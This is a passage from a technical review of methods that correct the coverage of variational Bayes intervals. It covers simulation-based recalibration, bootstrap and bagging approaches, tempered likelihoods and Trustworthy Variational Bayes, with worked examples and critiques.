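This rescales the interval by √c_i, whereas the z-score rule would rescale by c_i. The preprint argues that the algorithm's error enters the pivot twice, because the refits misstate the variance by a factor c_i and the true values come from a fit that has already misstated it by the same factor. Savitsky and Gershunskaya therefore divide the pivot by √c_i twice, which makes its variance c_i², but the real fit needs only one factor of c_i.

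An optional step corrects m_i for bias by adding m_i minus the average refitted mean. Another version of the interval uses the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the pivots instead of those of the fitted distribution, so it does not depend on the fitted distribution being normal.

### Coverage before and after the correction

Savitsky and Gershunskaya tested the procedure on a simple model with 150 domains and on the full employment model with 166. They also applied it to a year of real survey data from the leisure industry, simulating new data sets from each month's fit and averaging the correction factors over the 12 months. The table shows the coverage of nominal 50% intervals, with average lengths in brackets.

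| Test | Original ADVI | Rescaled | Pivot version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 53.1% (1.02) | 49.3% (0.94) | 49.2% (0.93) |
| Full model | 62.5% (0.62) | 55.9% (0.54) | 54.9% (0.53) |
| Monthly fits, range over the year | 57% to 60% | 52% to 55% | 50% to 53% |

ADVI's intervals were too wide, although Savitsky and Gershunskaya had expected the mean-field assumption to make them too narrow. A correction that could only widen intervals would have made them worse. The tables cover only 50% intervals, which depend on the middle of the distribution, so they are weak evidence about 95% intervals.

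In the monthly test, the true values came from the fitted model, so the test does not show how often the intervals contain actual employment. The correction factors changed little enough over the year that the Bureau could save computation by calculating them once, from about 100 refits, and reusing them each month.

### Does the error enter twice?

We can check the argument for taking the square root on the running example. Suppose that its posterior, with ρ = 0.9, comes from a regression with a flat prior and known noise. The error of a refitted mean then depends only on the simulated noise, not on the true value, so drawing the true values from a fit that is too narrow does not affect the pivot. The pivot's variance is 1/0.19 = 5.26, which is the full factor by which the fitted variance should be multiplied. The preprint's rule multiplies it by only the square root of this, 2.29. That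 widens the interval from ±0.85 to ±1.29, which covers 80%, whereas the z-score rule gives ±1.96 and covers 95%.

The result is similar in the toy example where the approximate posterior is three times too narrow. The pivot has a standard deviation of 2.18, so the rule widens the interval by a factor of 1.48 instead of 3. When y = 0, the corrected 95% interval contains 67% of the exact posterior probability.

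The published tests were unlikely to reveal this weakness, because ADVI's errors in them were small. However, the monthly results are consistent with a correction that is too small, since the rescaled intervals still covered more than 50% in every month.

### True values from the prior or from the fit?

Savitsky and Gershunskaya also tried drawing the true values from the prior. This gave nominal coverage for the simple model but not for more complex ones that also estimate each domain's sampling variance. They suggest that a complex model's prior rarely generates data like the real data, so the correction reflects how the algorithm behaves on the wrong kind of data. Even in the simple model, they add, drawing from the prior gave longer intervals than drawing from the fit.

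Earlier, the one-observation example of Cai and colleagues gave exact intervals the wrong coverage when the true values came from the posterior given y. Rescaling with those refits would therefore change the exact posterior, which a sound procedure should leave alone. With noise standard deviation σ, the z-scores have

mean σy / (1 + σ²)^(3/2) and variance 1 − σ²/(1 + σ²)²

At σ = 1, the mean is 0.35y and the standard deviation is 0.87. The procedure therefore narrows a correct posterior by 13%. If the correction includes a shift, it also moves the posterior's centre from y/2 to 3y/4, which undoes half of the prior's pull towards 0 because the procedure treats that pull as an error.

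| Observation y | Exact 95% interval | After recalibration | Exact posterior probability inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.39 to 1.39 | −1.20 to 1.20 | 91% |
| 1 | −0.89 to 1.89 | −0.45 to 1.95 | 89% |
| 3 | 0.11 to 2.89 | 1.05 to 3.45 | 73% |

Savitsky and Gershunskaya's bias step produces the same shift, to 3y/4. They left it out of their simulations because ADVI's point estimates were accurate and the step added noise, and leaving it out avoided most of the damage.

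The narrowing remains, and it explains much of their result for the simple model. Each domain in that model has one observation with σ = 1, so the calculation applies almost exactly. The square root of 0.87 is 0.93, so the procedure would shorten even exact intervals by 7% and lower their coverage from 50% to 47%. ADVI's intervals were about 7% too long and the procedure shortened them by 8%, so the coverage of 49.3% is partly a coincidence. The procedure's shorter intervals are also not a reason to avoid using the prior, because the exact intervals are longer than the procedure's too.

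Cai and colleagues give a reason why true values drawn from the fit might still work in hierarchical models. With many groups, the data determine the overall mean and the variation between groups precisely, and the drawn effects of all the groups, taken together, look like draws from the prior. In the simple model, z-scores pooled over all 150 domains would have a standard deviation of 1. But Savitsky and Gershunskaya compute a separate factor for each domain and subtract that domain's average pivot, which brings the standard deviation back to 0.87.

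The source of the true values matters less as the data become more informative. If the one-observation example had ten observations, the narrowing would be 4%, and with a hundred it would be 0.5%. An analyst can safely draw true values from the fit for a parameter that the data determine well, but not for the effect of a small group. Posterior SBC avoids this problem, but it measures the error of a fit to a larger data set.

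### Moving the ends of an interval

*Simultaneous adjustment of bias and coverage probabilities for confidence intervals* (Menéndez, Fan and colleagues, 2014) describes an older method that aims for frequentist coverage and corrects each end of the interval separately. It simulates many data sets with the parameter set to a single point estimate and computes an interval from each. It then adds the 2.5% quantile of (estimate − simulated lower end) to the lower end of the real interval, and the 97.5% quantile of (estimate − simulated upper end) to the upper end. In the regression version of the running example, this also turns ±0.85 into ±1.96.

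They tested it on a model of extreme rainfall at 50 locations. Its full likelihood is intractable, so they used a likelihood built from pairs of locations, which treats dependent pairs as if they were independent. This gives good estimates but intervals that are much too narrow, as mean-field VI often does. In four versions of the model, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 9% to 54% of the time before the correction and 92% to 96% of the time after it. Sandwich intervals did about as well but needed a formula that is hard to derive for many models.

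The method assumes that the point estimate converges to the true value, but in the mixture with hard labels, the estimate converges to 1.167 when the true θ is 1. Estimates from data simulated at 1.167 have a bias of 0.120, so the correction moves the centre to 1.047. With 1,000 observations, this raises coverage from almost zero to about 57%. Some error remains because the bias at 1.167 is smaller than the bias at the true value. Repeating the correction from the new estimate would reduce it further.

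The method can make intervals worse when there is little data and the prior is informative. In the one-observation example, applying it to the exact interval with the posterior mean as the point estimate gives 3y/4 ± 0.98. Coverage falls from 99.4% to 81% at θ = 0, and from 78% to 71% at θ = 2.

### Corrections that depend on the data

A single factor works poorly if the algorithm's error varies between data sets. Suppose an algorithm's intervals are exact for half of the simulated data sets and three times too narrow for the other half. The coverage search gives a factor of 2.5, which makes the average coverage 95%. But the rescaled intervals contain almost 100% of the posterior for the first half and 90% for the second. The analyst needs the factor for data sets that resemble the real one.

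Rodrigues, Prangle and Sisson (2017), in *Recalibration*, give more weight to such data sets. They developed the method for approximate Bayesian computation but say it also applies to variational fits.

1. Simulate true values and data sets, and weight each data set by its closeness to the real data, measured with a few summary statistics.
2. For each simulated data set, compute the probability p that the fit assigns to values below the true one, separately for every parameter.
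3. Find the value with that same probability below it in the fit to the real data. This value becomes a draw from the corrected posterior.

If the true parameter values tend to lie far out in the tails of the fits to simulated data, the corrected draws lie far out in the tails of the fit to the real data. The method therefore corrects width, bias and skewness together, without assuming a shape for the posterior.

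It can also recover correlations, because all the parameters in a corrected draw come from the same simulated truth. In the running example at ρ = 0.9, the corrected draws have the right variances and correlation, so the intervals for the sum and the difference are also correct. With a fit this narrow, about 15% of the true values lie beyond the range of 1,000 draws from the fit, so the analyst should compute p from the formula for q instead of counting draws.

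The correction is exact only if the relation between the fitted and exact posteriors is the same for the weighted data sets as for the real one. With many summary statistics, few simulated data sets come close to the real data, as in approximate Bayesian computation.

Cai and colleagues cite another method, published by Yu and colleagues in 2021, that uses means and variances instead of quantiles. It relies on the law of total variance, under which the prior variance equals the average posterior variance plus the variance of the posterior mean. In the one-observation example, the exact posterior gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. The posterior that is three times too narrow gives 1/18 + 1/2 = 0.56, which falls short of 1 by 0.44, the amount by which its variance is too small.

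### Score calibration

Bon, Nott and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian score calibration for approximate models*, choose the correction by optimisation. They look for a shift and a rescaling of the approximate draws that make the corrected distributions predict the simulated true values as well as possible. To measure this, they use the energy score. For a distribution U and a true value θ it is

½ × (average distance between two draws from U) − (average distance from a draw to θ)

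The second term is higher when draws are close to the truth, and the first offsets the advantage of a distribution that is too narrow. No distribution has a higher average score than the exact posterior. The method needs only a few hundred simulations from the target model, and the fits can use a substitute model that takes less computation. *Flexible Transformations for Bayesian Score Calibration* (2026) extends the approach beyond simple transformations.

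Their theory also suggests a way to resolve the disagreement about where to draw the true values. The analyst can draw them from any distribution that covers the prior's range, such as one concentrated near the real data, if they weight each simulated pair by the prior density divided by the density used for the draw. In the one-observation example, these weights would remove the spurious shift and narrowing in Cai and colleagues' calculation.

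The weights become erratic when the sampling distribution is much narrower than the prior. If the true values come from the exact posterior, the tail shape k of the weights is 0.5 with one observation and 0.91 with ten, above the limit of 0.7 for reliable importance sampling. Bon and colleagues therefore allow a further weight that depends only on the simulated data set. This weight can give more influence to data sets similar to the real one, and the best possible answer is still the exact posterior. A simple shift and rescaling may not reach it, however. If the centres of the fits miss by varying amounts, as in the eight-schools model, the best rescaling again gives intervals that are too wide.

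### When the simulations come from the wrong model

All these methods simulate data from the analyst's model, so they correct only errors the algorithm makes when that model is true. In the earlier regression, where the noise variance was three times the assumed one, the simulated data would have too little noise. The z-score rule would turn the mean-field intervals into the exact posterior's intervals, raising their coverage from 38% to 74%, but would not detect the remaining undercoverage.

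Savitsky and Gershunskaya therefore compared data simulated from their fitted model with the real survey data before correcting anything. The simulated estimates and variances were distributed and correlated similarly to the real ones. Savitsky and Gershunskaya expect the correction to work only when the model passes such a check. A model can pass and still misrepresent the noise in ways the comparison does not cover, which is a reason to resample the observed data instead of simulating new data.

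## Bootstrapping the data and tempering the likelihood

Resampling the observed data preserves their actual noise, whereas data simulated from a fitted model contain only the noise the model allows. A correction based on resampling can therefore account for a wrong model as well as a poor approximation. Some of these corrections set the width of an interval directly from how much the estimates vary when the model is refitted to each resample. Others use the refits to choose a power ω for the likelihood, which widens the fitted distribution until its intervals have the right coverage.

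### The bootstrap of a variational estimate

The bootstrap treats the observed data as a stand-in for the population they came from. *On the use of bootstrap with variational inference* (Chen, Wang and Erosheva, 2017) applies it to variational estimates in four steps.

1. Fit the approximation to the data and record the estimate.
2. Draw n observations from the n observed ones, with replacement. Some appear several times, and about 37% do not appear at all.
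3. Refit and record the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 200 times, and take the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the refitted estimates as the ends of the interval.

The bootstrap intervals do not use the variances of the fitted distributions, so it does not matter that those variances are too small. Suppose the running example at ρ = 0.9 comes from a large regression with a flat prior. The mean-field estimates are then the least-squares estimates, and across resamples they have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The bootstrap intervals for θ1, the sum and the difference all reach 95% coverage. This holds even when the actual noise variance is three times the assumed one, whereas the exact posterior's interval for θ1 then covers 74%.

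Chen and colleagues also describe a pivotal interval, which can be more accurate in small samples. For each resample, the method divides the distance between the refitted and original estimates by a sandwich standard error computed from that resample. The 95% point of the absolute values of these ratios then replaces 1.96. Their printed formula uses the 97.5% point, which would give 97.5% coverage.

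They prove that both intervals reach nominal coverage in large samples when the number of parameters d is fixed, and also when d grows, provided that d²/n goes to zero. This condition is demanding. They applied the intervals to a survey of 5,934 older Americans who answered 16 yes-or-no questions about disability. The model describes each person as a mixture of several typical profiles, with 17 parameters per profile, so d²/n is already 0.44 with three profiles. Sandwich standard errors were hard to derive, but the simple percentile interval only required refitting the model.

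Like sandwich intervals, bootstrap intervals cover the value that the estimate converges to. In the mixture with hard labels at θ = 1, they contain the true value about 45% of the time with 100 observations and almost never with 1,000. Chen and colleagues warn against simulating the new data sets from the fitted model, because any bias in the estimate carries over to the simulated data.

The bias matters less when comparing two populations. If two samples come from the same distribution, their variational estimates converge to the same value, even if that value is wrong. A bootstrap test of whether the two estimates differ therefore remains valid, and Chen and colleagues proposed one for comparing the 1989 and 1994 waves of the survey.

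If a model has group effects, the bootstrap should resample whole groups. If it has interchangeable clusters, every refit should start from the original estimate, as Chen and colleagues recommend, because otherwise the cluster labels may swap between refits and inflate the spread of the estimates. This also keeps the refits near one solution, so the interval omits any uncertainty about which solution is right.

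### Variational bagging

The plain bootstrap keeps only the centre of each refit, whereas bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating) averages the whole fitted distributions over the resamples. Bagging exact posteriors is called BayesBag. Fan and colleagues replace each exact posterior with a mean-field fit, which makes the refits computationally feasible.

A draw from the bagged distribution comes from a randomly chosen refit. Its variance therefore has two parts, the variance within a refit and the variance of the centres between refits. Let each resample contain M observations, and let c = M/n. Fan and colleagues prove that in large samples the covariance of the bagged distribution is

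(1/n) × (1/c) × (Ṽ⁻¹ + V⁻¹DV⁻¹)

Here Ṽ is V with its off-diagonal entries set to zero, so Ṽ⁻¹ is the usual mean-field covariance. The second term is the sandwich covariance, which includes the correlations that the mean-field fit leaves out.

With M = n, the bagged distribution is wider than it needs to be. In the running example at ρ = 0.9, θ1 has variance 0.19 + 1 = 1.19, and its 95% interval has 97% coverage. The interval for the difference θ1 − θ2 is 70% too wide. Fan and colleagues prove that, for models without local latent variables, in the limit the bagged distribution's joint 95% regions cover the value that the estimate converges to at least 95% of the time, even if the model is wrong. In the hard-label mixture, the extra width raises coverage at n = 100 from 64% to 85%, but at n = 1,000 coverage is only about 0.03%.

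The theorem uses Wang and Blei's formula for the width of each refit, and that formula fails for mixtures with uncertain labels. In the soft-label mixture at θ = 1, the formula gives a bagged variance of 2.72/n. Each refit actually has variance 1/n, so the bagged variance is 2.36/n. The interval still covers 99%, because this variance exceeds the target of 1.36/n.

### Does halving the variances work?

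Fan and colleagues state that when the model is correct, Ṽ⁻¹ and the sandwich covariance have the same diagonal. The bagged variances would then be exactly twice the correct ones, so they suggest that analysts who trust their model could halve the variances and leave the covariances unchanged.

The two diagonals agree only if the parameters are uncorrelated. The paper's own example estimates the two means of a normal distribution with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, from 500 observations. In units of 1/n, the mean-field variance of each mean is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 and the bagged variance is 1.75. Half the bagged variance is 0.875, which is below the target of 1.

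The resulting 95% interval is 6% too narrow and has 93% coverage. Fan and colleagues compared bagging with MCMC by plotting credible regions, where an error of this size is hard to see.

Stronger correlations make the adjustment worse. At ρ = 0.9 the halved variance is 0.595 and the interval covers 87%. The covariance stays at 0.9, which is larger than either variance, so the adjusted matrix gives the difference θ1 − θ2 a variance of −0.61. This variance is negative at any correlation above 0.73.

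### Choosing the size of the resamples

Fan and colleagues give another rule, meant for models that may be wrong, that does work for a single quantity. Let v be its mean-field variance and v* its bagged variance with M = n. The rule sets

M = n × v* / (v* − v)

In the example with correlation 0.5, this gives M = 1.75n, or 875 observations per resample. The bagged variance becomes 1.75/1.75 = 1, which is correct, but the covariance falls from the correct 0.5 to 0.286. As a result, the interval for the sum of the two means covers 93% and the interval for their difference covers 98%. Correct coverage for the sum or the difference requires a different M, computed from the variances of that quantity.

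The rule works because v* − v is the variance of the centres across refits, which is the sandwich variance. An analyst who has the refits with M = n can therefore compute the covariance matrix of their centres directly, without a second round of fits. In large samples this matrix is right for every weighted sum of the parameters. Bagging is more useful in small samples, because it also keeps the shape of the fitted distributions. For small samples, Fan and colleagues adopt a longer formula for M, by Huggins and Miller, that accounts for the prior.

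The number of refits matters more than Fan and colleagues suggest. They recommend about 200 but report that five are often enough. A standard deviation estimated from five refits has a typical relative error of 35%, compared with 13% for 30 refits and 5% for 200. With 30 or more refits, the bagged regions in their normal example were close to the MCMC regions.

Their other experiments provide little evidence about intervals for parameters. When they fitted normal mixtures to data with heavier tails, the middle halves of the bagged distributions matched the actual variation of the estimates better than those of the exact posterior or the mean-field fit, but they did not measure coverage. In regressions with neural networks, bagging with ten resamples of size 2n raised the coverage of 95% prediction intervals from about 93% to 95%. However, they measured this coverage on the training data,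 and intervals for new observations depend mostly on the noise.

Fan and colleagues also present bagging as a way to represent a posterior with several peaks, because fits to different resamples can reach different peaks. But the proportion of refits that reach a peak depends on the starting points and the optimiser's behaviour, so it need not equal the peak's posterior probability.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

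A fractional posterior weakens the data's influence by raising the likelihood to a power ω:

p_ω(θ | y) ∝ p(θ) p(y | θ)^ω

With ω = 0.25, 1,000 observations count as 250. If the prior is flat and the posterior is normal, tempering divides every variance by ω, so the intervals become 1/√ω times as wide. Intervals from a mean-field fit to the fractional posterior widen by the same factor.

For models with local latent variables, Liu and Li use fractional VB, a method by Yang and colleagues that tempers both the model for the latent variables and the model for the data. In a mixture, the formula for the label probabilities stays the same, but the algorithm multiplies each cluster's count of observations by ω when it updates the mixing weights, means and covariances. An existing program needs only small changes to do this.

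Lowering ω can reduce coverage when the prior is informative and the data are few, because it widens the interval but also moves its centre towards the prior mean. In the one-observation example, the fractional posterior is N(ωy/(1 + ω), 1/(1 + ω)). At θ = 3, the 95% interval contains θ 41% of the time with ω = 1 and 12% of the time with ω = 0.5, and no value of ω raises coverage above about 61%.

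Even with a flat prior, a single power ω cannot correct every interval. In the running example at ρ = 0.9, ω must be 0.19 for θ1, 0.1 for the sum and 1.9 for the difference. The table compares the corrections in that example, assuming a large sample and a correct model.

| Method | Coverage for θ1 | Coverage for θ1 + θ2 | Coverage for θ1 − θ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field fit | 61% | 46% | 99% |
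| Bootstrap of the fitted means | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Bagging, M = n | 97% | 96% | 99.9% |
| Bagging, M = n, variances halved | 87% | 92% | Negative variance |
| Bagging, M = 1.19n, chosen for θ1 | 95% | 94% | 99.8% |
| Mean-field fit with ω = 0.19, chosen for θ1 | 95% | 84% | Over 99.9% |

### Syring and Martin's algorithm

The right ω depends on the unknown distribution of the data. Syring and Martin (2018), in *Calibrating general posterior credible regions*, estimate ω with the bootstrap.

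1. Draw B bootstrap data sets, for example 200, and pick a starting value of ω.
2. Compute a 95% credible region from each bootstrap data set with the current ω.
3. Find the share of these regions that contain the estimate from the original data, which stands in for the truth.
4. Stop if the share is close enough to 95%. Otherwise lower ω if the share is too small, raise it if the share is too large, and return to step 2.

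The adjustments in step 4 get smaller with each round, so that the noise in the estimated coverage averages out.

The paper uses the simplest misspecified model to show why a solution should exist. If the observations have variance ψ² and the model fixes it at σ², the right choice is ω = σ²/ψ² at every nominal level. For the exact posterior, ω should therefore be 1/3 when the actual noise variance is three times the assumed one. For general models, the paper gives an asymptotic argument but no complete proof for the algorithm, which combines the bootstrap with random draws and a search.

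In a regression with 50 observations whose noise varied with the predictors, the exact posterior's intervals covered the true value 87% to 94% of the time, depending on the coefficient. After calibration, they covered it 93% to 98% of the time. Each run took 30 to 50 seconds.

Syring and Martin also tested a variational fit to an equal mixture of two normal distributions with means −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 1. Over 5,000 simulated data sets, the nominal 95% intervals for the means had 92% coverage before calibration and 96% after it, while their average length rose from 0.55 to 0.67. In this test, ω multiplies the standard deviation of the fitted distribution instead of acting as a power of the likelihood. Changing ω therefore doesn't move the centre of the intervals, and each bootstrap data set needs only one fit because the analyst can rescale its intervals for every ω.

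A single scale cannot correct a posterior's shape. Syring and Martin show this with a pairwise likelihood like the one Menéndez and colleagues used for extreme rainfall. Its posterior was far too narrow, and it was rounder than the exact one. Calibration gave ω = 0.015, which widened intervals about eightfold. The interval for the mean then matched the exact one, but the interval for the variance was somewhat too wide.

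In *Fast and Locally Adaptive Bayesian Quantile Smoothing using Calibrated Variational Approximations*, Onizuka, Hashimoto and Sugasawa (2022) give each parameter its own scale instead of using a single one. Their method estimates how a quantile of the data, such as the median, changes along a sequence. They fit a mean-field approximation, refit it to bootstrap data sets, and widen the interval at each position until it contains 95% of the refitted means there. The interval's width therefore comes from the spread of those means, as in the plain bootstrap.

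They tested five quantiles with 100 observations, normal noise and a trend that jumps between constant levels. The table shows the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals under the horseshoe prior, one of the two they used.

| Quantile | Mean-field | Mean-field, calibrated | MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 93% | 76% |
| 25% | 48% | 92% | 95% |
| 50% | 61% | 90% | 97% |
| 75% | 46% | 92% | 94% |
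| 95% | 19% | 92% | 76% |

MCMC undercovered for the extreme quantiles, where the working likelihood did not match the data. Resampling gave better coverage than the exact posterior in this case. With skewed noise, however, the calibrated interval for the median had only 86% coverage.

### Trustworthy Variational Bayes, step by step

Liu and Li's method, Trustworthy Variational Bayes (TVB), changes Syring and Martin's algorithm by using fractional VB and by splitting the data, so that the stand-in for the true parameter value comes from different observations than the intervals. Liu and Li argue that using the same data for both makes the estimated coverage too high. They recommend a version that uses a grid of ω values.

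1. Choose a grid, for example 100 values between 0.001 and 1, evenly spaced on the log scale.
2. For each ω, split the data at random into two halves.
3. Fit the first half with that ω, and use the posterior mean as the stand-in for the truth.
4. Draw B bootstrap data sets from the second half, and fit each with the same ω.
5. Store all the fits in a table.
6. For the quantity of interest, compute the interval from every bootstrap fit, and find the share that contain the stand-in. This share is the estimated coverage for that ω.
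7. Pick the ω whose estimated coverage is closest to 95%, and read the interval off the fit to the full data with that ω.

The other version starts at ω = 1 and adjusts it step by step, which requires new fits for each quantity.

Liu and Li prove that the final interval's coverage approaches 95% as n and B grow. The theorem assumes that:

- the estimate of the quantity converges to the true value for every ω on the grid
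- the likelihoods and the ends of the intervals vary smoothly, in a technical sense that the bootstrap theory needs
- exactly one ω in the allowed range gives 95% coverage.

The first assumption rules out the mixture with hard labels, and the last rules out intervals that are already too wide, such as the one for θ1 − θ2 in the running example, because the allowed range stops at 1.

They tested the method on 500 simulated data sets per setting, using two models. The first was a mixture of two normal clusters in two dimensions, centred at (0, 0) and (2, 2), with 1,000 to 3,000 observations. The quantity of interest was the mixing weight, whose true value was 0.65. The second was a mixture of two regressions, and the quantity of interest was the sum of all the coefficients. For both models, the plots show that ordinary variational intervals cover the true value too rarely, while the corrected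 intervals have coverage close to 95%. The corrected intervals also had better coverage than those from a version of Syring and Martin's algorithm adapted to fractional VB. With 500 data sets, each coverage figure has a standard error of about one percentage point.

### Testing the sample split

The weak point is the stand-in for the truth. The proof requires the stand-in's error to go to zero, but the interval's width goes to zero at the same rate. An error as large as the interval still changes whether the interval contains the stand-in.

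The simplest case is the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, a flat prior and an exact posterior, so that the intervals have 95% coverage at ω = 1. Let s be the standard error of the mean of half the data. Three independent errors, each with standard deviation s, separate the stand-in from the centre of a bootstrap interval:

- the error of the first half's mean
- the error of the second half's mean
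- the variation that the bootstrap adds to the second half.

Their sum has a standard deviation of √3 s, while the interval extends only 1.96s on each side. The average estimated coverage is therefore

2Φ(1.96/√3) − 1 = 74%

so the method would judge a correct interval to be badly overconfident. More data do not help, because s cancels out. The estimate also varies a lot between splits. It is 95% if the two halves happen to have the same mean, and 48% if their means differ by 2s.

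Because the coverage estimate is too low on average, the method picks an ω that is too small. In this model, the grid rule gives intervals roughly 40% too wide on average, with coverage of about 98%. Syring and Martin's version does not have this problem here because it does not split the data. Only the bootstrap variation then separates the stand-in from the interval's centre, and the estimated coverage at ω = 1 is 95%.

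This calculation shows that convergence of the estimate to the truth is not enough to justify the split. It does not show that TVB overcovers in every model. Liu and Li's simulations gave coverage close to 95% for the models and quantities they tested, but the theorem gives less assurance for other models than it appears to.

### The Old Faithful example

Liu and Li also applied the method to the 272 Old Faithful eruptions, using each eruption's duration and the waiting time to the next one. They fitted a mixture of two normal clusters, one for long eruptions and one for short. The ordinary variational interval for the share of long eruptions is 0.584 to 0.698, and the corrected one is 0.538 to 0.726.

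If every eruption's cluster were known, the share would be a simple proportion. Its 95% interval would be

0.641 ± 1.96 × √(0.641 × 0.359 / 272) = 0.641 ± 0.057

which is 0.584 to 0.698, the same as the uncorrected interval to three decimals. The labels are in fact nearly certain here. The widths of the reported intervals imply that durations vary by about 0.4 minutes within each cluster, and the cluster means are 2.2 minutes apart. The usual reason for overconfidence in mixing weights, uncertain labels, therefore hardly applies.

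The corrected interval is 65% wider than the proportion's. Splitting the data may explain this, since the normal-mean calculation shows that it can add about this much width. We can't confirm that from one data set, because nobody knows the true share and the clusters may not be normal. But the extra width is not evidence that the original interval was wrong.

The intervals for the cluster means show how much ω varies between quantities in the same fit.

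| Quantity | Ordinary interval | Corrected interval | ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean duration, long eruptions (minutes) | 4.22 to 4.35 | 4.22 to 4.35 | 1.000 |
| Mean waiting time, long eruptions (minutes) | 79.06 to 80.85 | 78.90 to 81.01 | 0.717 |
| Mean duration, short eruptions (minutes) | 1.98 to 2.13 | 1.90 to 2.35 | 0.265 |
| Mean waiting time, short eruptions (minutes) | 53.49 to 55.91 | 52.01 to 60.37 | 0.127 |

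The last interval became about three and a half times as wide, and its centre moved from 54.7 to 56.2 minutes, which is outside the original interval. With ω = 0.127, the roughly 98 short eruptions count as about 12, so the prior and the other cluster probably influence the estimate much more. After a shift like this, an analyst should not treat the corrected interval as just a wider version of the original.

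### What the refits require

With 200 bootstrap data sets, the plain bootstrap takes 200 fits, which can be reused for every quantity. Rescaling standard deviations, as in Syring and Martin's mixture test, also takes 200. Bagging takes about 50 to 200 fits for each value of M.

TVB with a grid of 100 values takes about 20,000 fits, most of them to half of the data. Liu and Li report 4.5 seconds for the variational fit to 3,000 observations in their mixture simulation. If a fit to half the data takes half as long, computing the table would take about 13 hours on one processor, compared with 15 minutes for the plain bootstrap. The analyst must choose ω separately for each quantity, but can use the same table each time without more fits.

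MCMC may be quicker for a model this small, since it took only about five minutes in Giordano and Broderick's tests on a similar mixture. If so, an analyst who trusts the model would gain little from 20,000 approximate fits. If the analyst doubts the model, they could use the plain bootstrap or Syring and Martin's rescaling with a small fraction of TVB's computation.
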